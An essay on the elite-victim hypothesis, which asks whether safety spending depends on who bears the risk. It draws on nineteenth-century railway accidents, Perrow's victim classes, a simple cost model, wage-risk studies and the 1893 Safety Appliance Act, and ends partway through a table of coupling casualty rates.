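# Who Bears the Risk: Victim Identity and Investment in Safety

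## The claim about victims and safety spending

Firms and governments spend unevenly on safety, and one explanation is that their spending depends on who the likely victims are. On this view, an industry spends freely when its decision-makers, or people with influence over them, could be killed, and too little when the dead would be workers, distant strangers or people not yet born. The elite-victim hypothesis is the narrower claim that safety improves when wealthy or powerful people are among the likely victims. "Safety investment" here means any money, time, equipment or output that a firm or government gives up, and any rules it adopts, to make harm less likely or less severe.

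The idea is nearly as old as passenger railways. In 1842 the English clergyman and essayist Sydney Smith made a joke of it, about bishops, after a train fire in France. On 8 May that year, a crowded train was returning to Paris from a royal celebration at Versailles when an axle broke on the leading locomotive. The second locomotive ran up over the first, burning coal spilled across the track, and three carriages piled on top of the wreck. The railway had locked the carriage doors, as European companies then commonly did. *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), by Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner for ten years, puts the dead at fifty-two or fifty-three; other estimates run as high as 200.

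Smith campaigned in the press against locked doors on English lines. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, told Parliament that a law would be inexpedient, that public opinion would soon persuade the companies, and that any old ladies or clergymen too timid to sit behind a lock could settle the matter with the directors. Peel, who could change the rule, rode the same trains, and in *The Locking-in Controversy* Smith imagined him in an overturned carriage, kicking and calling in vain for the Speaker until only ashes remained. A writer in The Spectator recalled five years later that Smith had also predicted nobody would act until a bishop had burned.

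The magazine's writer recalled the prophecy after a fire in 1847 under the floor of a Great Western carriage with Bishop Philpotts inside. The bishop survived, and the writer judged that half the prophecy had come true. By then the complaint had shifted from locks to passengers having no way to call the driver, and the writer supposed that the directors would now allow some rough alarm signal "at least to episcopal travellers".

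The story is weak evidence for the claim. The Great Western stopped locking its doors in May 1842, within three weeks of the Versailles fire, after the Board of Trade admonished it, as The Spectator's *Ignis Fatuus* reported at the time. No bishop had been harmed. Earlier casualties had also included prominent people. The explorer Admiral Dumont d'Urville died at Versailles with his wife and son, and William Huskisson, a member of Parliament and former cabinet minister, was killed by a locomotive on the day the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830. Adams also describes a first-class train on that line that left the rails in 1836 and rolled down a twenty-foot embankment with its passengers locked in. By luck nobody died. English companies were still locking in wealthy passengers six years later, and stopped only after the Versailles fire killed some fifty people in one afternoon.

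### Four classes of victim

The modern form of the argument owes most to the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow. The main thesis of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) concerns technology: where the parts of a system interact in ways nobody foresaw, and failures spread too fast to stop, some accidents are inevitable. But Perrow also thought that a judgment about risk should depend on whom the accident would hurt, and sorted victims by their relation to the system:

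- First-party victims operate the system, like the pilot of an aircraft.
- Second-party victims are in the system or use it without operating it, like passengers on a ship.
- Third-party victims are bystanders, like people on the ground where an airliner crashes.
- Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, like children whom radiation harms before birth.

Perrow wrote that from operators to future generations "the number of persons involved rises geometrically", while compensation for the risk shrinks and knowledge of it fades. A pilot, for example, is paid and has some idea of the danger. Piccard's 2011 summary of *Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, adds that people in the fourth-party class receive no benefit from the activity but still carry much of its burden. Bystanders have little more choice about the risk, since airports and nuclear plants stand close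 to every large city.

Perrow's scheme sorts people by position rather than status. A unionized airline captain and a freighter deckhand are both first-party victims, and a countess and an emigrant on the same liner are both second-party victims. The four classes alone therefore cannot test the elite-victim hypothesis without some measure of how much influence the people in each class have.

Perrow left out what *Normal Accidents* calls "run of the mill pollution", on the ground that it is not an accident. A 1985 review of the book in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law called this a serious weakness, and it is one for the argument about victims. If the identity of victims matters anywhere, it should matter for pollution, because smoke and waste do their damage gradually, to people who may never learn the cause.

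### Airlines and shipping

Perrow's best-known application of the idea compares air travel with merchant shipping. Perrow called the airline system "error-reducing" and the marine system "error-inducing", partly because of who dies in accidents. Members of Congress fly, and pilots have a strong union. When an airliner crashes, investigators can readily identify the victims and those at fault, and the families can go to court. Passengers who lose confidence can stay at home. Shipowners from many countries used Liberia's flag, and Perrow wrote that "Elites do not sail on Liberian tankers." The identifiable victims at sea are mostly low-status seafarers with weak unions or none, while the victims of oil and toxic spills are anonymous, scattered at random and slow to show the effects.

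Perrow's 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* shows how such differences can affect practice. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and a controller's message. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of that hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had none. The federal aviation regulator had tried a national scheme in the late 1960s, which failed because pilots and controllers would not support it. A version run by NASA began in 1975. It promised immunity in all but extreme cases and drew more than 4,000 reports a year. Pilots had enough standing to refuse a bad scheme and get a better one, and Perrow wished for a similar scheme in shipping.

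The 1967 wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, by contrast, harmed people on the coast who had no part in choosing the ship's route. The captain took a passage through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because the oil company's agent had warned that missing the high tide would mean a five-day wait. The ship struck rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil along the coasts of the English Channel. The longer route would have been a safety investment of six hours, plus the risk of a five-day delay. Perrow admits that nobody knows quite why the captain made each choice that day, but the schedule clearly put pressure on him.

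The comparison has two weaknesses. Perrow lists at least five things that favour airlines, and a single pair of industries cannot show which of them made the difference. Airlines had also done less well than their advantages would suggest. According to the 1985 review, Perrow thought airlines "uniquely favored to support safety efforts" because their profits depended on safety, but still found that their record had failed to improve.

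### Three versions of the claim

The claim about victims bundles together three mechanisms, which can operate separately.

Under the exposure version of the claim, people spend on safety when they face the danger themselves. Smith's picture of Peel in flames fits this version, as do legislators who fly. Perrow's 1999 edition adds the case of Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss drug company that knew a pesticide process created dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. In Perrow's account, the company would not allow the process in Switzerland, where it had its headquarters, but ran it at Seveso in northern Italy. A reactor there later blew its contents over the neighbouring community. Perrow's reading is plausible, but Swiss regulators or Italian costs could also explain the choice of site, and only the company's own papers could distinguish between these motives.

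On the power version of the claim, safety spending depends on whether the people at risk can make trouble for the decision-makers through a union, a vote, a newspaper or a court, even if the decision-makers are in no danger themselves. A pilots' strike, for example, can worry airline executives who never board their own aircraft.

In the cost version of the claim, a firm spends on safety when the harm it causes costs it money through higher wages, liability, insurance, fines or lost customers, even if the danger is not shared and the victim is not powerful. The share of the harm that the firm does not bear is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. The book uses the word broadly, to cover large accidents, cleanup after toxic spills, and acid rain that drifts across the Canadian border.

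Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives an example that isolates the cost version fairly well. A large reinsurance company (a firm that insures other insurers) found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks carefully. It cut its staff of property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to sign up dangerous properties for the premiums. Fires and explosions increased, but trading gains more than covered the claims, and the public bore the other losses. The company cut back on careful inspection because it was no longer profitable, not because the potential victims had become poorer or weaker. Perrow does not name the company, so the example illustrates a mechanism but is little evidence of how common it is.

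The versions often overlap. A right to sue gives victims power and also costs the firm money, so evidence that firms take more care where people can sue supports the power and cost versions equally. A case that would distinguish the cost and exposure versions is a strict law that makes employers pay in full for every injury to a poor and unorganized workforce. Safety spending should rise under the cost version but stay the same under the exposure version, because directors would face no more danger than before. The remedies differ too. If cost is what matters, a tax or a liability rule can protect people who have no influence, provided that someone else has enough influence to pass it.

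### Rival explanations

Four other explanations could produce the same pattern without any regard for who the victims are.

One is that many deaths in a single event draw attention, while the same number spread over a year do not. Adams opens by observing that people are lavish with human life so long as it ends in customary ways. Typhoid changes little, while each railroad "horror" brings inquiries, inventions and new precautions. The Spectator's writer had complained in 1842 that the public put up with drunken ship's masters, unsound boilers and scattered railway deaths, but that the whole country was in an uproar when forty people burned at once. Airliner crashes kill many people at once and in public, while seafarers and factory workers mostly die one at a time.

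Some hazards are also cheaper to fix. A railway can unlock a door for almost nothing, although The Spectator's writer worried that nervous or frolicsome passengers would jump out of moving trains. Letting a passenger signal to the driver was harder, and by 1847 railway managers had put great effort into it without finding a method that satisfied them. Passengers' rank cannot explain this difference, because the same passengers on the same trains got one remedy within weeks and were still waiting for the other five years later.

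Customers can also respond to an accident by leaving. After the Versailles fire, French travellers avoided steam trains where they could, and promoters of lines then under construction took steps to use horses. This rival explanation counts against the elite-victim hypothesis, because passengers need only an alternative, not influence. It fits the cost version, because losing customers is one way that harm to victims costs a firm money. A deckhand who needs the wage has a poor alternative, and a family living beside a chemical plant may have none.

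Finally, safety equipment may pay for itself in output or protected property. The DuPont company's gunpowder mills in Delaware had thick masonry on three sides and a flimsy wall facing the river, so that an explosion would blow out over the water. The design spared the neighbouring mills and the stored powder, but it could have done little for anyone inside. At Seveso, according to Perrow, the safety device protected the plant by venting the poison through a stack, from which it drifted over the neighbours. Perrow also found that technical improvements at sea that might have reduced accidents mostly let owners demand more from their ships. A total for "safety" spending would include all of these measures.

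### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the claim would compare cases where the hazard and the cost of preventing it are the same and only the victims differ. If spending still differed, the victims' identity would be the likely reason. Comparing airlines with tankers falls well short of this test because they differ in nearly every way.

Adams describes two accidents that are more closely matched. In July 1856, an excursion train full of Sunday-school children collided head-on with another train on a single-track curve at Camphill, near Philadelphia, killing sixty-six people. In July 1864, a coal train on the Erie railway collided on a curve with a train carrying some 850 Confederate prisoners of war, after a telegraph operator wrongly reported the track clear. About sixty soldiers and several of the train crew died. Adams calls Camphill heart-rending and spends pages on it, but he covers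 the Erie wreck in a footnote, where he notes that it "excited at the time hardly any notice". The burial party put each dead Union guard in his own box and the Confederates four to a box.

The two collisions were closely matched in kind and in number of deaths, but their victims were very different. However, the Erie wreck happened during some of the most important operations of a war, and Adams thought the timing mattered. Public attention is also only a step towards spending on safety. The status of the dead may affect how much people care, but this comparison doesn't show whether a railroad would have bought a better signalling system sooner for one group than for the other.

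Even a well-matched comparison can fail if one group's deaths go uncounted. Perrow's encyclopedia article describes American petrochemical plants that handed their most dangerous maintenance work to non-union contractors with inexperienced and poorly paid staff. Those workers' deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

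## Why the identity of victims could change what a firm spends

A firm has to decide how much to spend on making its operations safer. A simple model shows how that amount could depend on who the victims are, even if the firm cares only about cost.

Let H be the harm, in dollars, that the firm expects to cause if it spends nothing on safety, and let s be its safety spending. Each extra dollar usually buys less safety than the one before, so the model takes the remaining harm to be H·e^(−s/c). The constant c stands for how expensive safety is: every c dollars of spending removes about 63% of whatever harm is left. Finally, r is the share of harm returned to the firm, the fraction of the damage that it pays for through wages, liability, insurance, fines or lost custom. The firm chooses s to minimize its total cost:

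s + r·H·e^(−s/c)

It should keep spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar. One more dollar prevents (H/c)·e^(−s/c) dollars of harm, and the firm saves only the fraction r of that. Setting the saving equal to one dollar and solving for s gives the best level of spending:

s* = c·ln(rH/c)

The remaining harm is then c/r. If rH is below c, even the first dollar doesn't pay for itself, so the firm spends nothing.

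Suppose that H is $100m and c is $10m.

| Share of harm returned to the firm (r) | Firm spends | Harm left | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.0m | $10m | $33m |
| 0.2 | $6.9m | $50m | $57m |
| 0.13 (full payment, due in 30 years) | $2.7m | $76m | $79m |
| 0.05 | nothing | $100m | $100m |

The third row shows the effect of delay. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a dollar due in 30 years costs a firm about 13 cents today, so a firm that will eventually pay for all the harm it causes behaves almost as if it would pay for very little of it. This matters for diseases that take a long time to appear, and even more for harm to people not yet born.

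In this example the firm spends nothing once r falls to 0.1. At r = 0.05 its first dollar would prevent $10 of harm but save the firm only 50 cents. Separate channels can add up, however. If wages returned 6% of the harm to the firm and courts returned another 6%, the firm would spend $1.8m, though it would spend nothing if only one of them did so.

The amount a firm pays for harm is a poor guide to how careful it is. Above the cutoff, the firm pays r times c/r, which is c. A firm with r = 1 and a firm with r = 0.2 therefore both pay $10m, although the second causes five times as much harm.

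The formula has no term for who gets hurt, but the victims' identity can matter by changing r, for example because a senator's widow can sue and a deckhand's cannot. It can also change the firm's estimate of H, if courts base damages for a death on the victim's lost earnings. The exposure version of the claim, in which decision-makers fear for their own lives, works like an r above 1. With r = 2, the firm would spend $30m and leave $5m of harm, and its last dollar would prevent only 50 cents of harm.

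### Wages

If workers know that a job is dangerous and can easily find another, an employer has to pay extra to fill it. This extra pay, which economists call a compensating wage differential, gives the firm a reason to prevent accidents even if no injured worker sues.

The idea that dangerous work pays more goes back to Adam Smith. In *On Wages and Profit in the different Employments of Labour and Stock*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he noted that a collier earned more in eight hours than a blacksmith did in twelve, for work that was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. But Smith made an exception for sailors, whom Perrow later thought badly protected. A London labourer could earn 40 to 45 shillings a month, while a merchant sailor earned 21 to 27 plus food. Smith thought that young people overrated their luck, and that wages rose for unhealthy trades but not for dangers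 that courage and skill might escape. He also expected pay to even out only among trades that were well known and long established in the neighbourhood, which would exclude a factory using a new chemical.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi gives the modern case for the theory in *Job Safety*. American workers in moderately risky blue-collar jobs face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 25,000 and earn about $280 a year extra for it. Among 25,000 such workers, one death is expected each year, and their employers pay $7m in extra wages. That $7m is the value of a statistical life, the total that workers require to accept one expected death. Employers who removed the danger could stop paying it, so r is close to 1 if the workers have judged the risk correctly. Viscusi estimates that all such premiums in the United States total $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars, about 5% of wages.

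The theory depends on workers knowing the risks, and surveys differ on whether they do. Viscusi cites a survey of 496 workers in which everyone in the most dangerous industries, such as logging, called their job dangerous. Shapiro (1998), in *Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, cites other data in which a third to a half of workers in high-injury occupations reported no significant hazard. Shapiro also cites the economist Walter Oi's argument that not every worker has to be informed. An employer has to pay enough to attract the last worker it needs to hire, so well-informed workers can raise pay for the rest. This works only if the employer cannot fill the jobs with people who know less.

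Historical wage data suggest that employers paid extra for dangerous work, but unevenly. In *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) estimated how much of the extra income workers could expect to lose through accidents was offset by higher wages. The figure was 63% in a Kansas sample from the 1880s, 38% in Maine in 1890 and 220% in California. They found no premium for women in Indianapolis or for children in New Jersey, possibly because those groups' risks were lower and varied less.

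Fishback and Kantor describe earlier work by Kim and Fishback, which found that railroad workers in riskier jobs earned more between 1892 and 1909. The premiums implied a value of $30,000 to $36,000 per life in 1967 dollars, roughly what a railroad worker could expect to earn in a lifetime, and slightly more than a year's income per non-fatal accident. If those figures are right, employers were already paying for most of the income that accidents destroyed. Lost income doesn't include pain or the value that workers and their families placed on a life beyond its wages, so r was lower when measured against the full harm.

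### The dispute over pay for danger

Dorman and Boden reply to Viscusi in *Risk without reward*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. Their main objection is that the theory assumes full employment. Where jobs are scarce, a worker who refuses a dangerous one may not find another, and workers with the same skills end up in good jobs and bad jobs. A bad job can both pay less and be more dangerous. Employers also have reason to hide hazards, and safety depends on maintenance and work pace, which employers decide day by day after the wage is agreed.

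They also doubt the measurements. Wage studies usually compare pay with the rate of fatal injuries, but about 5,000 Americans a year die of injuries at work, while an estimated 26,000 to 72,000 die of work-related diseases. If disease deaths were ten times as common as injury deaths and fell on the same jobs, the true payment per expected death would be about a tenth of the usual estimate. In the worked example, the firm stops spending at an r of 0.1. When Dorman and a co-author added the characteristics of industries to the comparison, only union members still seemed to earn extra for danger.

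Differences between groups in extra pay for dangerous work bear most directly on victims' identity. A 2003 study by Viscusi found that the percentage rise in wages for a given increase in the risk of death was a little under 60% as large for Black workers as for white workers. Later work by Viscusi and a colleague found that Mexican immigrants earned less in riskier industries. In nine of ten American studies that compared them, union members got more extra pay for danger than other workers did. Dorman and Boden attribute this pattern to bargaining power, but concede that the flaws they find in such studies may distort it too. They are right to concede this, because a critic who rejects the estimates cannot rely much on the differences between them.

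Studies of unemployment support their argument better, because they find that workers were underpaid for danger when jobs were scarce. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, showed with American data that the chance of losing a job lowers the wage premium for injury risk. *Labor Market Tightness, Wage Inequality and Workplace Amenities* found that in Hungary a five-point fall in unemployment raised the premium by about a fifth of what workers would give up to avoid the risk.

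The evidence on employers' market power gives the critics less support. Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025), in *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that wages were lower where a few employers dominated hiring, but the risk premium was higher relative to the wage, so the implied value of a life was no lower. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reviewed the field and found that newer methods had solved some old problems and revealed others, including bias from the way people move between jobs.

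Unions also make pay for risk harder to interpret. Kim and Fishback (1993), in *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroding, 1892–1945*, found that railroad workers' pay for risk shrank as unions and federal intervention grew. Kim and Fishback (1999), in *The Impact of Institutional Change on Compensating Wage Differentials for Accident Risk*, found a similar fall in South Korea after the government relaxed its restrictions on unions in 1987. Dorman and Boden suggest this may be because unions often refuse danger money and demand safer conditions instead. A small premium may therefore reflect either a weak workforce or a strong one, and wage data alone cannot show which.

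On this evidence, the wage channel probably works when dangers are visible and workers can find other jobs. It is weak for diseases that develop slowly and for workers who cannot afford to quit, and it does nothing for bystanders, because the firm pays them no wage.

### Courts, insurers and customers

Courts could in principle make the firm bear the full cost of the harm. According to Richard Posner, a leading scholar of law and economics, this requires damages equal to the full social cost of the accident, which in the model means r = 1. American law before about 1910 fell far short of that for workers. An injured worker had to prove the employer's negligence, and the employer could still escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or been careless, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident.

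Fishback and Kantor collected surveys of what the families of dead workers outside the railroads received. More than four in ten got nothing from the employer. Counting these families, the average payment was 56% of one year's earnings, or roughly 3% to 6% of the lost future wages, which were worth ten to twenty years' earnings.

Average payments could be low even if the law was strong enough. Under a negligence rule, a careful employer owes nothing, and the threat of paying in full can keep employers careful even if few ever pay. But if the law had worked this way, the families of men killed by negligence should have received large sums. In three of the four surveys with enough detail, fewer than 1% of families got more than four years' earnings. Most cases settled out of court, partly because a final decision could take up to four years and the witnesses often worked for the defendant.

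The same records offer little evidence that courts or employers discriminated by origin. Fishback and Kantor found that immigrants in Michigan were no less likely to receive payment for injuries, and that birthplace made no difference to payments after deaths in Illinois coal mines. Most of Michigan's immigrants came from northern Europe or Canada, so the Michigan finding may not apply to groups that faced more hostility. Workers who hired a lawyer tended to receive higher payments, but few injured workers could easily afford one.

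Legislatures can change r deliberately, as they did with workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay set benefits regardless of fault. Employers can recover some of this cost by paying lower wages. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, report that non-union coal miners' wages fell by enough to cover the new benefits in full, while union miners' wages fell much less.

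Insurance can strengthen or weaken these effects. If an insurer sets each firm's premium by that firm's own record, an accident raises the firm's costs even though the insurer pays the victim. If every firm in an industry pays the same rate, the other firms bear most of the cost of any one firm's accident. Viscusi writes that workers' compensation premiums follow injury records closely, particularly for large firms. Shapiro notes that insurance arrangements can reduce the incentive to prevent accidents, and that employers pay almost none of the cost of occupational illness.

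Customers raise r by leaving, as French travellers did after the Versailles fire. They can raise it above 1, because frightened customers may avoid an airline for far longer than the danger justifies. But this fear mainly protects customers themselves, and people who buy petrol do not usually know which tanker carried it.

### Regulation and who gets it

A regulator can fine a firm for unsafe practice, which raises r, or order it to spend a given amount. r still matters under an order, because the firm has to find it worthwhile to obey. Suppose a rule requires the $23m that a firm with r = 1 would choose. A firm with r = 0.2 would save $8.1m by ignoring the rule, and a firm with r = 0.05 would save $18.5m. To deter a firm, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed these savings, which are largest for the firms that most need the rule. Viscusi argues that American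 penalties have been too small to matter much. In 2002 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, imposed $149m in fines, while wage premiums for risk were more than 1,600 times as large by Viscusi's estimate.

Governments also have to pass the rules. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group gets enough of the benefit to make the effort worthwhile, while members of a large group can leave the work to others and still share the result. Suppose the firm with r = 0.05 has a million neighbours. The $23m rule would reduce their expected harm by $90m, or $90 each, and each neighbour would get that benefit whether or not they campaigned for the rule. The firm would lose $18.5m, which gives it a strong reason to hire lobbyists.

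James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, took the argument further in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking whether the costs and benefits of a rule fall on a few people or on many. A pollution rule typically costs a few firms a lot and helps many people a little. Wilson thought such rules could still pass if a campaigner, journalist or politician roused the public, often with the help of a scandal. Job safety is different because workers in one trade, like the firms, are a compact group and may already have a union. EPI credits pressure from the labour movement for the American job safety law of 1970.

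Powerful victims may not push a firm to improve, because the wealthy are usually the first who can afford to leave instead of complaining. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described how Nigeria's state railway stayed bad although trucks were taking its freight. The public treasury covered its losses, so losing customers put little pressure on it to improve, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained loudest.

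### Shared hazards and private protection

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that modern hazards such as smog and radioactive fallout cross class boundaries and eventually harm even the people who profit from them. He summarized this as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". If this were generally true, the elite-victim hypothesis would predict strong protection against these hazards, because nobody could be sure of escaping them. But Beck accepted that many risks still fall hardest on the poor.

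The opposing view is that wealthy people can pay to avoid a hazard and then have no reason to support public protection. They can live upwind, filter their water or build a stronger house. In Hirschman's terms, they exit and no longer use their voice to press for protection. Everyone may face the same hazard at first, but influential people expect less harm from it once they have protected themselves.

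In *Earthquake fatalities*, Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005) tested a version of this view. In their model, a society can reduce earthquake deaths through collective action such as building codes, stronger structures and zoning, but its members have to agree on who pays, and they may fail to do so when inequality is high. The relatively wealthy then protect only themselves, leaving the poor exposed. They studied 269 large earthquakes from 1960 to 2002, controlling for magnitude, depth and distance from population centres, and found strong support for the model's prediction that low income and inequality together raise the death toll.

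Earthquakes suit the question well because nobody chooses where they strike based on the victims' income. But a link between inequality and deaths across countries does not show that rich households reinforced their own homes and then blocked a building code. Unequal countries may also have weaker governments. Kenny, in a World Bank paper, observes that building rules in many developing countries seem to have little effect, perhaps because governments lack the capacity to enforce them. Weak enforcement would lead to more deaths even if the rich supported the rules.

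### What each channel predicts

The channels point to different places where spending should rise or fall.

| If this channel matters most | Safety spending should |
|---|---|
| Wages | rise when unemployment falls, and respond more to visible accidents than to slow disease |
| Courts | rise when a legal defence disappears or awards grow, even if the victims are poor |
| Insurance | be higher in firms whose premiums follow their own record than in similar firms that pay a flat rate |
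| Customers | be higher where the victims buy the product and can switch, and ignore bystanders |
| Regulation | bunch at the legal minimum, and fall short of it where inspectors seldom come |
| Political organization | be higher where the people at risk are few, concentrated or already in a union |
| Private protection | fall once influential people can protect themselves, even if the hazard is unchanged |
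| Decision-makers' own exposure | change when executives or legislators start or stop sharing the danger, whatever the law |

Differences in the cost of safety can hide all of these effects. With r = 1 and H = $100m, a firm with c = $5m spends $15m and leaves $5m of harm. A firm with c = $20m spends $32m and leaves $20m of harm. One industry can spend about twice as much on safety as another and still do four times the damage, even though both pay in full for the harm they cause.

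## Passengers and brakemen on American railroads

American railroads in the late nineteenth century make comparison easier because one company could buy the same safety device for two groups of people. The railroads ran passenger and freight trains over the same track, and from the early 1870s they could fit the same brake to either. The brake protected both customers and crew on passenger trains, but mainly the crew on freight trains.

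### The brakeman's work

The engineer of an early freight train could at most brake the locomotive, and many locomotives had no power brake. To stop the train, the engineer whistled and the brakemen climbed onto the car roofs. Each car had an iron hand wheel on an upright shaft, and turning it wound up a chain that pulled the brake shoes against the car's wheels. A brakeman tightened one brake, then walked along the roof of the moving train and stepped across the gap to tighten the next, sometimes in the dark or over ice. Men slipped off or struck low bridges. Hutchinson (2012), in *A Dangerous Ride*, reports that falls from trains killed about 500 railroad employees in one year around 1890, a quarter of all who died at work.

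Coupling was the other dangerous job. An iron link and two pins held each pair of cars together. As one car rolled towards another, a brakeman stood between them, guided the link into a socket on the approaching car, dropped a pin through it and got out. To uncouple the cars, he had to go back in and pull the pin. Coupling designs varied, and few cars had handholds (McDonald 1993, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*).

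*Courting Risk* (Williams-Searle, 1999) describes the accident of Edward Laughlin, a 21-year-old brakeman at Ackley, Iowa, in September 1868. Laughlin rode two freight cars down a grade towards a mail car, hopped off and ran ahead to make the coupling. He had coupled thousands of cars before. This time the cars were rolling too fast, their bumpers did not line up, and the end of a brake rod drove into his stomach.

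George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1868, let the engineer brake every car with one lever by sending compressed air down a pipe along the train. If a hose burst, the brakes failed. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman 1984) describes how Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1873 reversed this arrangement. Each car carried its own tank of compressed air, and pressure in the pipe held the brakes off. When the engineer let air out of the pipe, a valve on each car sent air from the tank to the brakes. A burst hose or a train breaking apart also emptied the pipe, so the train stopped without anyone climbing onto a roof.

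With Ely Janney's automatic coupler, brakemen no longer had to stand between cars to couple or uncouple them. Its two hooked jaws locked when the cars met, and a lever at the side of the car released them.

### Why passengers came first

Almost every American passenger train had air brakes by 1877, according to Usselman. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal regulator founded in 1887, published the first reliable national count for 1889. That year, 95% of passenger locomotives and 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did.

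Railroads had strong reasons to stop passenger trains quickly. Adams describes an express that derailed near Angola, New York, in 1867, about 1,200 feet before a bridge. The crew could not stop it in that distance. The last car fell fifty feet, its stoves set it alight, and some forty-one people died. Wrecks like this frightened many Americans into staying off trains. Adams thought the courts and public opinion held companies "to a most rigid responsibility" when passengers died.

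Better brakes also earned money, because a train that could stop quickly could run faster. Hutchinson points out that a railroad could sell passengers a half-hour saving between Baltimore and New York, while a company shipping copper from Montana would hardly care.

None of these reasons depended on passengers being rich. The Angola train had an emigrant coach as well as three first-class ones, and a brake that stopped one coach would have stopped them all.

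Injured trainmen cost the railroads much less. Laughlin's employer paid his salary for six months, which Williams-Searle calls unusually generous, but his medicine alone cost $400. Men who wanted help usually had to give up the right to sue. E. B. Jessup, who lost a foot after a coupling accident in 1884, could not read and signed such a waiver believing it was a receipt. He also signed on the promise of a job, but when he arrived to start work there was none.

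The economic historian Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 before a 1908 federal liability law raised the amount. At $200 each, the 310 coupling deaths recorded in 1893 would have cost the whole industry about $62,000, or roughly five cents per freight car. Injuries cost more, and Kim and Fishback found that riskier railroad jobs paid somewhat better. Even so, a railroad that considered only death claims had almost no reason to replace its couplers.

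By 1882 the Pennsylvania Railroad had bought air brakes for some of its livestock cars, whose cargo Usselman's notes describe as valuable. This fits the cost version of the claim, though livestock cars may also have been easier to keep together in one train.

### Counting the dead

The ICC's first national accident statistics, for the year to June 1889, recorded 1,972 railroad employees killed and 20,028 injured. Among trainmen, the people who worked on moving trains, one in 117 died that year and one in 12 was injured. In 1893 the figures were one in 115 and one in nine. The companies wrote the reports themselves, and Williams-Searle thinks they left out many injuries.

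Earlier counts had missed most of these deaths. A table that McDonald reproduces lists only 370 employee deaths for 1889. Its headings include road defects, negligence and obstructions, but not coupling or falls from roofs. It appears to cover only train wrecks, the accidents that newspapers reported. If so, the public did not hear about roughly four in five deaths.

Passengers were far safer than trainmen. *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage 1998) reports 24 passenger deaths per billion passenger miles in 1890. At that rate, a passenger would have had to travel about 350,000 miles in a year to face a trainman's risk of death.

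British trainmen were also safer, dying at a rate of 4.26 per thousand in 1889 against 8.52 in the United States, according to Aldrich. The two groups may not match exactly, since the British figure covers guards, brakemen and shunters. British law is unlikely to explain the gap, because Parliament had not yet passed a safety law specifically for railway staff. Aldrich's explanation is that American railroads built cheaply and used few signals because they carried mostly freight over long distances, with light traffic. Their passengers were also at greater risk than British ones, so the national gap is weak evidence on whether companies valued workers less than customers.

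### The Safety Appliance Act

Powerful people had been among the victims of railroad accidents for decades. In 1853 a series of wrecks killed 234 people and injured the president-elect, but Savage finds no major political intervention for another thirty years. Webster Wagner, a New York state senator who built railroad cars, blocked a bill for a state railroad commission. After he died in a collision at Spuyten Duyvil in 1882, the state set up the commission. This seems to support the elite-victim hypothesis, but Wagner's death also removed an opponent of the bill, as it would have whatever the cause.

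The campaign for freight brakes and couplers came from people with less influence. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, a union, lobbied for a law on air brakes from 1874, with little result. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa railroad commissioner, joined the Order of Railway Conductors and other workers' organizations to press for a state law. Iowa passed one in 1890, and it became a model for Congress. The campaigners could cite national figures from the Interstate Commerce Commission. Henry Cabot Lodge, an economically conservative congressman, wrote in 1892 that trainmen "suffer as if they were fighting a war".

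The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, became law on 2 March 1893. For trains in interstate commerce, it set these requirements:

- From 1 July 1895, every car needed handholds at its ends and sides, and every freight car a coupling at a standard height.
- From 1 January 1898, every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes.
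- From the same date, every car needed couplers that locked on impact and that a worker could release without going between the cars.

A railroad owed $100 for each violation, half of what Aldrich estimated a worker's death had cost it. But it could be fined for every unequipped car it used, whether or not anyone got hurt.

Under Section 8, an employer could no longer argue that a worker injured by illegal equipment had accepted the risk, even if the worker had known about the danger. The Act left the employer's other defences in place. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad also could not excuse illegal equipment by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

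The Act also let the ICC grant extensions. Railroads asked for more time, many citing the depression of the mid-1890s, and the commission moved the deadline for brakes and couplers to 1 August 1900.

By 1893 about 97% of passenger cars already had air brakes, so the Safety Appliance Act did most for freight crews. Members of Congress rode trains but did not face the brakemen's risks, so the claim that lawmakers act on dangers they share explains the Act poorly. The claim that they respond to victims with political power explains it better, since the trainmen had unions, votes and an official count of their dead. Even so, the Act came nearly twenty years after the engineers' campaign began.

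### Before and after

McDonald reproduces a table of trainmen killed and injured while coupling cars. Dividing by the number of trainmen employed gives these rates:

| Year | Trainmen employed | Coupling deaths per 1,000 | Coupling injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
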